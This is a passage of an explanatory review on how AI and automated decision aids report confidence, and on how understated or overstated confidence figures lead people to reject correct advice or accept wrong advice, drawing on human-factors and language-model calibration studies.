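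These results are uncertain. The two groups also differed on a third email, for reasons the researchers could not explain, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing nine emails. The lights also did not make the work feel easier.

### Wording that points towards accepting or rejecting

Advice with a 60% chance of being correct can fairly be described as "probably right", which gives operators a reason to accept it, or as "could well be wrong", which gives them a reason to look for another answer. Calling it "low confidence" also favours rejection, even though the advice is more likely right than wrong. A percentage is more neutral, but a designer still has to choose whether to show a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of error.

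The direction of the wording can even conflict with the number. Spain and Bliss's aid, for example, announced a possible target beside a figure of 25%, so whether an operator reports a target depends on whether they follow the words or the number.

To measure how much a phrase's direction matters, an experimenter would have to change the phrase while keeping the probability the same. Replacing "highly confident" with "slightly confident" doesn't do this, because it also makes the advice seem less likely to be right. If acceptance then fell, operators could be responding sensibly to the lower probability, reacting to the words, or both.

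### "Highly", "moderately" and "slightly" confident

Fregosi and colleagues used labels of this kind and reported separately how people responded to correct and wrong advice. Their 184 participants chose among five answers to each of 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had been right on about a quarter.

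The researchers measured acceptance as odds. Converted to approximate percentages, their results are:

| The system is... | People who started wrong and switched to the AI's correct answer | People who started right and gave up their answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "highly confident" | 60–65% | About 30% |
| "moderately confident" | About 40% | 5–10% |
| "slightly confident" | 15–20% | 10–15% |

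Low confidence helped people keep some correct answers, but it also led them to reject a lot of good advice. When the AI was right but only "slightly confident", more than four in five of those who needed its help rejected its advice. They also rated such advice as less useful than highly confident advice, at 1.87 out of 4 compared with 2.48.

The labels were too unreliable to justify this much influence. On the 15 puzzles where the AI's answer was labelled "highly" or "slightly" confident, the label matched the answer's correctness only eight times. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the two matched and by only two where they conflicted. Nobody had told participants that the labels were so unreliable, and someone who takes "slightly confident" at face value has good reason to discount the advice.

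The size of the effect is also uncertain. Each label always appeared with the same puzzles, in the same order, so some of the differences between rows may come from the puzzles. Because the labels weren't based on percentages, the experiment can't show whether people would have treated "slightly confident" differently from an equivalent number.

### The same aid in different formats

Keeping the aid the same and changing only how it reports its confidence isolates the effect of format better. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes three experiments in which a total of 113 people judged whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange. A simulated aid, right 93% of the time, gave its judgement first. In two of the experiments it also displayed a rating, as in "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". People knew that a higher rating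 meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely.

The rating was a measure of signal strength, and the published details of the aid make it possible to convert it into a probability:

| Chance that the aid is right | Likelihood ratio | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1.53 |

All three columns contain the same information, but few people would guess that 0.14 means 60% and 0.73 means 90%, so it is unsurprising that people more or less ignored the rating. With the aid's help, sensitivity (here, how well people told orange images from blue) rose by 0.48 in the first experiment with ratings and by 0.55 in the experiment without them, a negligible difference. A third experiment restored the ratings and added points for correct answers, and sensitivity rose by 0.58.

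People used the aid poorly whether or not they saw a rating. They were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but would have reached 93% by accepting all its advice. Someone who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the aid would have been right about 88% of the time. Ideal use of both the image and the rating would have given about 96%.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether clearer formats would help, using the same task and an equally reliable aid. Two experiments compared raw values, likelihood ratios and confidence ratings, and a third compared words alone with words plus a visual scale. Performance was similar in every format and remained well short of the ideal, which suggests that obscure ratings were not the problem.

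This is good evidence that a clearer format does little to help people combine an aid's judgement with their own. It is weaker evidence about acceptance at low confidence, because a format could make people reject more advice, both correct and wrong, without changing their sensitivity. Also, if the later aid produced its confidence in the same way as the 2017 one, only three or four recommendations in every hundred would have had less than a 60% chance of being right, and nearly 80 would have had more than 90%. People could therefore have treated "60%" and its verbal equivalent very differently with almost no effect on their overall score.

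Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, also tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People came closest to ideal performance with the less reliable aids, but only because ignoring a very poor aid is the best strategy.

The display affected how people relied on an aid in at least one experiment. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a simulated combat task in which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of showing the chances that a soldier was friend or foe. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display showed the chances as a random mesh instead of a pie chart, and when it integrated them with other information instead of showing them separately.

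### Numbers, pies and faces

Price suspected in 2012 that percentages take effort to interpret and that people would respond more naturally to a face. In the first of two studies, 30 people identified confidence levels of 25%, 50% and 75% from numbers, bars, pies, colours, worded categories and cartoon faces, sometimes while playing a block-matching game. Colours alone took 1.5 seconds to read, compared with 1.0 for a bar with a number on it. During the game, people took 1.6 seconds to read a pie chart with the number and 2.0 without it.

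The second study found no corresponding differences in trust. Its 100 participants chose prescription drug plans with a simulated aid. Four groups saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie chart with a number, worded categories with a number, or a face that was sad at 25%, neutral at 50% and happy at 75%. A fifth saw no confidence information. The four displays produced no significant differences in trust, accuracy, decision time or use of the aid's advice. But with only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

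Price scored use of the advice from 1 for immediate rejection to 4 for immediate acceptance, with the middle scores for people who looked at alternatives first. In one block of the task, stated confidence matched how often the advice was right. In the other, the advice was right 67% of the time whatever the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Advice right | Score with a display | Score without a display |
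|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 2.10 | 2.19 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| 75% | 75% | 3.15 | 2.94 |
| 25% | 67% | 2.65 | 2.78 |
| 50% | 67% | 3.38 | 3.54 |
| 75% | 67% | 3.13 | 2.99 |

The last three rows are weak evidence that a low figure makes people reject good advice. People who saw 25% followed the aid less than people who saw 75%, although the advice was equally good, and Price took this to mean that they relied on the figure when they shouldn't have. But people who never saw a figure behaved in much the same way, and both groups followed the aid most at the 50% level. Something other than the figure must explain most of the pattern, perhaps the particular questions at each level.

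The displays may still have had a small effect. In both blocks, the difference between the scores at 25% and 75% was about 0.3 points larger for people with a display. But participants could also check the recommended plan against a table of prices and benefits, which was a better guide to whether the plan was right than a face or a percentage.

### Which percentage to show

Even a plain number can mislead if it answers the wrong question. Du and colleagues gave 60 students a simulated threat detector and varied which facts they learned about it. In one half of the experiment, the detector raised 24 alerts in 50 trials. Thirteen were real threats and 11 were false alarms. It stayed silent on the other 26 trials and missed two threats. All of the following figures describe this one detector:

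| What the students learned | Left the detector's silence unchecked | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| It is right 74% of the time | 47% | 10.6 |
| Its alerts are right 54% of the time, and its silences 92% | 84% | 11.0 |
| It detects 87% of threats, and stays silent in 69% of safe cases | 38% | 9.9 |

The students also had to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick. They could see only one task at a time, so each check took time away from the circle. Those who knew how often the detector was right when it stayed silent checked its silences least. Those who knew the detection rates got the lowest scores, both with this detector and with a better one.

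An operator who hears an alert needs to know the chance that the threat is real, which is 54%. The 87% figure is the chance of an alert when there is a threat, and converting it to the 54% figure requires knowing how common threats are. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of safe bags. If one bag in a hundred contains a threat, an alarm is right only 16% of the time.

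The 74% figure also obscures the difference between the detector's fairly weak alerts and its very dependable silences. Because it averages the two, it makes the alerts look more reliable than they are and the silences less reliable. A student who learned only this figure therefore had more reason to check when the detector was silent than one who knew how dependable the silences were.

However, the kind of figure made no significant difference to trust or to how often students reported a threat without checking. Du and colleagues suggest that some students checked alerts because they found the joystick task boring. All silent trials looked the same from the joystick task, so if it was worth leaving one unchecked, the ideal rate for leaving them unchecked was 100%, rather than the 92% that Du and colleagues use.

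The students saw percentages, and Du and colleagues note that people reason more accurately about such problems when given frequencies, such as "13 of 24 alerts". Markus and colleagues describe the evidence for frequencies as inconclusive. The advantage may be smaller for a message like "right 6 times in 10", because it already gives the operator the probability they need.

### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm sounds when the evidence for a danger passes a threshold and otherwise stays silent. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several thresholds, so "warning" might mean a probable danger and "caution" a possible one. It reports case confidence through its choice of words.

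Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared the two types in a simulated security check at a subway station. Operators looked for weapons and other forbidden items, which were in 30 of every 100 bags. These are the expected results for the most reliable of three simulated aids, which was right 90% of the time:

| Alarm | Message | Bags, of 100 | Message right |
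|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages | "Danger" | 34 | 79% |
| Two messages | "Safe" | 66 | 95% |
| Four messages | "Danger" | 27 | 89% |
| Four messages | "Warning" | 7 | 43% |
| Four messages | "Possible safe" | 9 | 78% |
| Four messages | "Safe" | 57 | 98% |

"Danger" is a more reliable sign of a weapon in the four-message alarm, because the doubtful cases now get a "Warning" instead. A "Warning" is more likely wrong than right, but still worth acting on if missing a weapon is at least a third worse than searching a harmless bag.

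The table also suggests why graded alarms can help busy people. The 16 bags marked "Warning" or "Possible safe" contain six of the aid's ten errors. An operator with time to check only 16 bags would find all six by checking these, but only about three by picking from the bags that the two-message alarm marked "Danger". This fits the finding that graded alarms have helped people who also had a second task. Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 paper cites six studies that found better performance with graded alarms or ratings, and two that did not.

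In Zhou's experiment, students using the graded alarm performed worst with the most reliable aid. Each of the 18 graduate students worked with an aid of one reliability and used both a two-message alarm and a graded alarm with four messages. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones, rose steadily with the aid's reliability when they used the two-message alarm. With the graded alarm, average sensitivity rose between 70% and 80% reliability, then fell to its lowest point, 1.87, at 90%. At that reliability, the aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.56, and students with the two-message alarm reached about 2.8.

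The difference between the alarms at 90% reliability was statistically significant, but the changes across reliability levels with the graded alarm were not. Each level had only six students, so the fall could be due to chance.

Zhou suggests that fine distinctions help little when an aid is nearly always right, and that the extra messages caused stress and confusion. The extra information can't do harm by itself, because an operator could treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", which would make the alarm equivalent to the two-message one.

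The students probably overrode some of the confident messages as well. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and rejected all 16 of the others would have a sensitivity of about 2.2, which is still above 1.87. The doubtful messages may have lowered the students' opinion of the whole system, but confusion, time pressure or overconfidence could have had the same effect. Counting how often students followed each of the four messages would help separate these explanations, but Zhou reports only their overall sensitivity.

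## Systems that report less confidence than their accuracy warrants

An operator can understand a confidence figure correctly, apply the acceptance rule and still reject good advice because the figure is too low. Suppose an aid reports 60% confidence on each of a hundred missions, and its advice is right on 85 of them. This aid is underconfident, meaning its stated confidence is lower than the share of its advice that is correct. The ship-steering aid in Pharmer and colleagues' experiment was underconfident on easy problems, where it reported 75–80% confidence and was never wrong.

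The damage from underreported confidence depends on how accurate the operator is without the aid. The table applies when there are two options, both kinds of error are equally harmful, and the operator's evidence is independent of the aid's.

| Operator's accuracy alone | Best response to a disagreement if the advice is 60% likely to be right | Best response if it is 85% likely | Correct advice rejected by trusting the 60% figure | Right decisions lost, of 100 |
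|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Accept | Accept | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | Keep own answer | Accept | 30 | 20 |
| 80% | Keep own answer | Accept | 17 | 5 |
| 90% | Keep own answer | Keep own answer | 8 or 9 | 0 |

If a system is right 85% of the time but reports 60% confidence, the low figure makes decisions less accurate only for operators whose own accuracy is between 60% and 85%. The least accurate operators in that range lose the most accuracy, because the aid would have helped them most.

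Low reported confidence can also lead an operator with no evidence of their own to a worse result, if accepting wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. Such an operator should accept a recommendation only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. The reported confidence is below that, so they will reject all hundred recommendations. Rejecting the 85 correct ones causes 85 units of harm, while accepting all hundred would have caused 60, four for each of the 15 wrong ones.

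### Why this is not a misreading

These operators correctly took 60% as the chance that the advice was right. They need a more accurate figure, or to be told that advice marked 60% is right 85% of the time. Better training in what confidence figures mean would not help them.

When an aid reports less confidence than its accuracy warrants, an experimenter could easily mistake the reason operators underrate it. Operators who judge the aid by its average confidence will estimate its reliability at 60% and, on a questionnaire, rate it far below its real reliability. Operators who take low confidence on a hard case as a sign of a poor system will also underrate it. The experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by giving other operators a calibrated aid, since people who misread low confidence should underrate that one too.

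Operators can discover underconfidence only by comparing a system's stated confidence with how often it is right. If a stated confidence of 60% were accurate, the chance of 17 or more correct recommendations out of 20 would be less than 2%, so a gap of 25 points can become clear quickly. A gap of ten points takes roughly a hundred outcomes to distinguish from luck. In many jobs, operators learn the outcome late or never.

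### An AI whose figures were ten points too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested underconfidence directly in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. The same research later appeared as *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, so the two titles are one piece of evidence. In the first of two online experiments, 126 people judged whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and could then change their own.

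The AI was right on 70% of the photographs for all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Everyone practised on ten photographs, answered questions about the AI and then judged 30 more photographs, without learning which answers were right.

| | Underconfident (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
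| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Disuse rate, as the researchers defined it | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Misuse rate, as the researchers defined it | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice, in points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

The disuse rates overstate how often people rejected correct advice, because Li and colleagues counted every correct recommendation that a person did not switch to, including those where the person had already chosen the same city. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs. People switched to about 5.7 of those answers when the AI was calibrated and 3.5 when it was underconfident.

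People working alone got 65% of such photographs right, so they probably agreed with about 14 of the 21 correct answers from the start and could have switched to the other seven or so. On this estimate, people rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them when the AI was underconfident, and about a quarter when it was calibrated.

Much of this extra disuse was a reasonable response to a false figure. Someone who is right 65% of the time should, on average, keep their own answer against an AI that is right 60% of the time and defer to one that is right 70% of the time. The low figures made the AI look less accurate than the person when it was actually more accurate. This compares only averages, because the confidence on individual photographs varied by up to 15 points either way. The researchers also matched only the calibrated AI's average confidence to its accuracy, which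 is a looser standard than calibration at each confidence level.

Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI (29%) recognised that its confidence was too low, and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too high. Guessing among the three possible answers would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most people thought the confidence matched the accuracy, which Li and colleagues describe as overtrust in the figures. But these people could check the figures only against their own answers. Even with feedback, they could have learned little from ten practice photographs, because an AI that is right 60% of the time will get at least seven out of ten right about 38% of the time.

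People with the underconfident AI rejected much more good advice than people with the calibrated one, but they did not clearly think less of the system. Ratings of the AI's overall capability hardly differed (4.93 out of 7 for the underconfident AI and 5.19 for the calibrated one), though with only 42 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

### What happened when people learned of the fault

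In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people in advance whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and explained the term with an example. During practice, they also learned whether each answer was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been. This time 32 of 42 people (76%) recognised underconfidence, but their decisions hardly improved.

| | Underconfident AI, no warning | Underconfident AI, with warning | Calibrated AI, with the same kind of notice |
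|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 40% | 45% | 59% |
| Disuse rate, as the researchers defined it | 83% | 80% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy, in points | 6.5 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| Trust in the AI's predictions, from 1 to 7 | 4.99 | 4.42 | 5.01 |
| Trust in its overall capability, from 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 4.28 | 4.91 |

People who were told that an AI was right more often than its confidence figures suggested trusted its predictions less, even though this should have made them more willing to accept its advice. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by the standards they use for each other and may mistake a lack of confidence for a lack of skill, which is close to the misreading discussed here.

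The results for the overconfident AI count against this explanation. Trust in that AI's predictions fell more after the corresponding warning, from 5.22 to 4.42, even though its confidence was too high. It seems more likely that people learned one of the AI's outputs was wrong and then trusted its other outputs less too. Across the second experiment, people who trusted the confidence figures less also tended to trust the predictions less (a correlation of 0.65).

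The warning was also hard to use. It gave the direction of the error but not its size. The example described an AI that reported 70% confidence and was right 90% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which was twice the real one. To correct the figures, a person would have had to remember the ten practice percentages, average them and compare the result with the AI's score.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so comparisons between the experiments are weaker than comparisons within them. But they did assign people at random within the second experiment, where those with the underconfident AI still gained 5.5 points less than those with the calibrated one. For the overconfident AI, the warning seems to have reduced the misuse rate from 41% to 32% but raised the disuse rate from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy did not change significantly.

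### Clinicians and a working model

Researchers who simulate an aid know that its low confidence figures are wrong, but a working model's low figures may reflect harder cases. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an online experiment with 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, recruited between January and August 2024. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from a working model that was right 81% of the time.

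The clinicians first judged ten images alone and ten with the model's suggestion but no figure. In three later rounds of ten, they also saw the probability the model gave to each diagnosis. The researchers counted anything under 90% as low confidence. Adding their estimated effects to the values without a figure gives these results:

| | No figure | Under 90% | 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a five-point scale | 3.03 | 2.87 | 3.13 |
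| Agreement, on a five-point scale | 3.22 | 3.04 | 3.33 |
| Diagnosis time (probably in minutes) | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 65% | 72% |

Trust and agreement fell significantly at low confidence, but by less than a fifth of a point, and diagnoses took about 50% longer. None of the three measures changed significantly at high confidence.

The paper reports that the 1.5-point fall in accuracy at high confidence was significant (p = 0.020) and the 8.7-point fall at low confidence was not (p = 0.675). These p-values were almost certainly swapped. As printed, they imply a standard error of about 21 points for the low-confidence estimate and less than one point for the high-confidence estimate. Swapping them makes both standard errors just under four points. If so, the significant fall in accuracy was at low confidence, and the paper loses the main support for its conclusion that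 high confidence led clinicians to rely too much on the model.

Even so, the low figures may not have caused the fall. The model produced them, probably for images that were also harder for the clinicians, and the round without figures always came before the rounds with them. The low-confidence category was also so broad that it included 89%, which is higher than the model's overall accuracy. Without knowing how often the model was right when its confidence was below 90%, nobody can tell whether it was underconfident or the clinicians agreed with it too rarely.

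### The case for cautious indicators

Designers who can't make confidence figures exact might prefer them to be too low rather than too high. In a study of chatbots published in October 2026, Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be better for people looking for information. They argue that a confident error reduces trust more than a hesitant correct answer does, and that people consider it worse to follow wrong advice than to miss correct advice.

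Most of the eight interviewees thought low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but tolerable, while high confidence in a wrong answer would be a serious failure. One expected to stop using AI after such an error. Another took a low-confidence label as a sign of openness, nearly the opposite of taking it as a sign of poor quality. However, the interviewees were aged 16 to 29 and were reacting to imagined situations.

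One interviewee took the confidence percentage to show how closely the answer followed its source. Under that reading, a chatbot could report 100% confidence in an accurate summary of a false article. Others used the figure mainly to decide how much checking to do. A designer who lowers all the figures as a precaution can't predict how each of these readers will respond.

The June 2025 experiment measured trust on a five-point scale before and after people learned whether a chatbot's answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. People would trust a chatbot less after an error whatever its confidence had been, so comparing low confidence in a correct answer with high confidence in a wrong one mixes the effect of confidence with the effect of correctness.

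It is fairer to compare only wrong answers. If the groups were about the same size, the published test statistics imply that trust fell roughly a quarter of a point more when the chatbot had expressed high confidence than when it had expressed low confidence. This difference is about a sixth of the average drop in trust after an error. Part of it may only reflect a higher starting point, since high confidence had slightly raised people's opinion of the chatbot beforehand.

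The argument from unequal harm has a different weakness, which is that the designer and the operator both allow for the same harm. If wrongly accepting advice is again four times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the operator already requires 80% confidence. Suppose the advice is 85% likely to be right but a cautious designer displays 75%. The operator will reject it, although accepting it has the lower expected harm (0.6 against 0.85, where wrongly rejecting advice counts as 1). The designer also can't know how serious an error would be for each operator, whereas an operator who sees an accurate figure can set their own threshold.

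Understated confidence figures help people who would otherwise accept too much advice, but they also lead people to reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answers reduced reliance on wrong answers but also made people more likely to reject correct ones. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, figures ten points too low reduced accuracy about as much as figures ten points too high. A designer would have reason to prefer the low figures only if accepting wrong advice did more harm than rejecting correct advice.

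The chatbot experiment can't settle how large the price would be. Its participants rated screenshots and never had to accept or reject an answer.

### Low certainty on correct verdicts

In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, along with verdicts generated by the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage and two documents that people could open. Participants chose either to use the model's verdict or to do more research.

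| Verdicts | How often people used them |
|---|---|
| Certainty above 50% | 62.6% |
| Certainty below 50% | 46.5% |
| Correct | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 35.7% |

The researchers chose the claims so that half the verdicts were correct at each level of certainty. Low-certainty verdicts were therefore as likely to be correct as high-certainty ones, but people used them 16 percentage points less often. If certainty had the same effect on correct and wrong verdicts, people used about 81% of the correct high-certainty verdicts and 65% of the correct low-certainty ones.

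People could not have known that the figures were uninformative, so their caution was reasonable. Choosing more research is also different from choosing the opposite verdict, and a careful fact-checker might do it even when the model is probably right. With only eight claims, some of the difference may come from the particular claims at each level.

One of the examples shows how a display can understate a model's confidence even if the model's own probabilities are sound. The model correctly judged a claim about windmills to be false, with a displayed certainty of 31%. That figure can't have been the chance that the verdict was right, because the model was choosing among three labels (true, false and not enough information), and the most probable of the three must have had a probability of at least 33%. Anyone who read the 31% that way would conclude that the verdict was probably wrong.

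The researchers calculated certainty from entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across the possible answers. On one common scale, 0% means an even spread and 100% means that all the probability is on one answer. If they used that scale, and the other two labels were equally probable, a certainty of 31% would correspond to a probability of about 74% for the verdict, and the screen could have shown "74% likely to be false" instead.

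### Whether current language models understate their confidence

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models report too much confidence more often than too little, though they differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. The questions covered physical reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

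| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 55% |
| Typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 7 points | 34 points |
| Main direction of the error | Too low | Too high |

Claude Opus 4.6 reported less confidence than its accuracy warranted on all four kinds of question. But the average shortfall can't have exceeded about seven points, which is less than the gap in Li and colleagues' experiment and far less than the gap between 60% and 85%. On a measure that combines accuracy and calibration, five of the 15 models scored worse than a system that guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence.

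The stronger models also tended to report about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, the rate expected from guessing among four options, although they were right much more often. A person with no other information should still accept such an answer. The low figure would do harm if it led someone with a weak hunch to prefer that hunch to the model's answer.

These models are all older than today's leading ones, and multiple-choice questions may not predict how a model reports confidence in longer work. Small models seem to be overconfident instead. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when someone simply asks for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right.

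A more recent and more capable model was also overconfident on much harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It settled far fewer than its estimates implied, although it tended to give higher probabilities to those it settled. Because the model left out every problem it rated below 50%, the study could not show whether it had underestimated itself on those.

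## What reduces the rejection of correct advice

If an aid reports 60% confidence in advice that is right 85% of the time, its designer should correct the stated confidence. But operators also reject correct advice when the stated confidence is accurate, and preventing that requires other measures.

An experimenter testing a remedy has to measure misuse as well as disuse, because persuading operators to accept more of all advice, right or wrong, will always reduce disuse. Suppose an operator accepts 60% of correct advice and rejects 92.5% of wrong advice. A supervisor urges them to be less suspicious, and both rates become 80%. The operator is no better at telling good advice from bad, but on a hundred missions where the advice is right 60 times, they now make 80 right decisions instead of 73. If the advice is right only 25 times in a hundred, they make about four fewer right decisions than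 before.

### Showing how the aid reached its advice

An operator who can see an aid's calculation can check it, and can accept the advice if the calculation is sound, even if the aid is often wrong. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a simulated aid, as they reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. In their experiment, 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles on 120 missions. For about half of them, the aid gave accurate information and the right plan on 65% of missions, and for the others it did so on 90%. (Some of its other recommendations were also right, despite errors in the information.)

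Within each group, about half saw only the aid's final scores for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of being spotted. The rest also saw how the aid had calculated the scores, including which conditions it had allowed for, such as thunderstorms, and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

The published averages and test statistics imply these approximate hit rates:

| | Less reliable aid | More reliable aid |
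|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 83% | 93% |
| Full calculation | 93% | 95% |

The difference between the two aids was no longer significant when people could see the full calculation. The fuller display had no significant overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice, so it didn't simply make them accept more advice.

The display also made no significant difference to trust, which people rated at 2.30 out of 5 for the less reliable aid and 3.14 for the more reliable one. So people who saw the full calculation accepted good advice from an aid they still thought was poor. Showing the calculation might therefore keep operators using an aid even if its low confidence figures have damaged their opinion of it.

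However, Gegoff and colleagues defined a hit unusually strictly. People had to choose the recommended plan when it was right and also say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Part of the improvement may therefore come from people spotting errors in the information more accurately rather than accepting more correct advice.

The fuller display did not stop people from accepting the more reliable aid's wrong advice either. Those who saw it rejected 65% of that advice, compared with 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the calculation less closely when the aid was usually right, but the experiment did not record where people looked.

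### Why the effect of low confidence remained

In the 2024 vehicle study, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the fuller display raised hit rates at both confidence levels, but students were still more suspicious of advice with the lower label. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to. In 2023, hit rates with the fuller display were so close to 100% that they had little room to differ, but response bias still differed by about 0.24 (going by the average rates, roughly −0.63 for the more reliable aid and −0.39 for the less reliable one). In 2024, response bias with the fuller display differed by 0.28 between the two confidence labels.

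Stated confidence should always have some effect on whether operators accept advice, because no operator checks perfectly, but the effect should be smaller for operators who check better. Under the acceptance rule, the ideal difference in bias between advice at 90% confidence and advice at 60% is 1.79/d′, which is 1.19 for an operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and 0.60 for one with a sensitivity of 3.

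The two studies also differed in how people learned that advice might be wrong. In the 2023 study, the researchers told people at the start that the aid was either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable", without giving the percentage, and people saw after each mission whether it had been right. In the 2024 study, a label beside each recommendation reminded students of the risk, so they could reject the advice without studying the calculation.

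Showing more of the calculation can also make people's decisions worse. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which showing more lowered both the correct rejection rate and people's sensitivity.

### Showing where the system is weak

A designer could instead show how often the system is right on similar cases, next to its overall accuracy. An operator who reads "right 60% of the time on cases like this, 75% overall" should be less likely to mistake a hard case for a poor system.

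*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested a display of this kind with 272 people and a working model. Participants judged whether each of 40 people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and working hours. The model was right about 32 of them. The researchers trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong, and used it to sort people into groups. One display showed the first model's accuracy for the group of the person being judged, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. Another showed the model's own confidence in each prediction.

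The published estimates imply roughly these acceptance rates for a participant of average age and practice score. A low figure is one below 80%, and the last column gives the actual average scores.

| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice with a low figure accepted | Wrong advice with a high figure accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 93% | 63% | 84% | 79.0% |
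| Prediction and overall accuracy | 94% | 70% | 88% | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 96% | 50% | 94% | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 97% | 48% | 91% | 81.5% |

Participants without any help were right 78% of the time, and accepting every prediction would have given 80%.

Showing overall accuracy alone seems to have raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice, although only the increase for correct advice was significant. The other two displays roughly halved the rejection of correct predictions, from about 7% to 3% or 4%. They also reduced acceptance of incorrect predictions when the displayed figure was low, but increased it when the figure was high.

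Behzad and colleagues did not separate correct predictions with low confidence figures from those with high ones. Participants accepted wrong advice less often when they saw a low figure, so they may well have accepted correct advice less often too, with all the improvement coming from predictions with high figures. The experiment therefore can't show that either display reduces disuse at low confidence.

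There is also little sign that describing the model's weak spots worked better than showing its confidence. The two displays did not differ significantly in how much wrong advice people accepted, and participants were no more likely to agree that the AI knew its own limitations. The second model predicted the first model's errors with only 66% accuracy.

### Hiding the advice

In its published guidance, Apple advises developers generally to avoid showing low-confidence results, and to set a confidence threshold below which features that make unprompted suggestions offer none. Poor suggestions annoy people and can make them lose trust in the feature. The advice applies only when low confidence corresponds to poor results, which Apple tells developers to check. Apple also describes a milder approach used in its Photos app, which asks people to confirm uncertain matches of a face before it shows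 more.

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust* suggests that designers of AI products consider hiding the confidence figure if it could create mistrust, while still showing the advice. For low-confidence cases, it also suggests showing several possible answers so that people use their own judgement. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, write that systems should tell people when recommendations are uncertain. To do this, a system has to show the uncertain recommendations.

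An operator who always rejects advice at 60% confidence would do better without seeing the advice. With no evidence of their own, they would choose at random and be right on about 50 of a hundred such missions, instead of 40. But they would be right on 60 if they accepted the advice.

Hiding low-confidence advice can also hurt more skilled operators. Suppose an operator knows the right plan on 50 of the hundred missions and can only guess on the other 50. Without advice, they will be right on about 75, which is better than the aid's 60. If they can see the advice, they can follow it whenever they would otherwise guess, and be right on 80. A designer who hides all advice below a fixed threshold can't know when the operator would be guessing.

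Hiding advice also makes disuse look lower than it is, because operators can't reject advice they haven't seen. A fair test would count all the correct advice that the system withheld or operators rejected.

### What happens to the advice that remains

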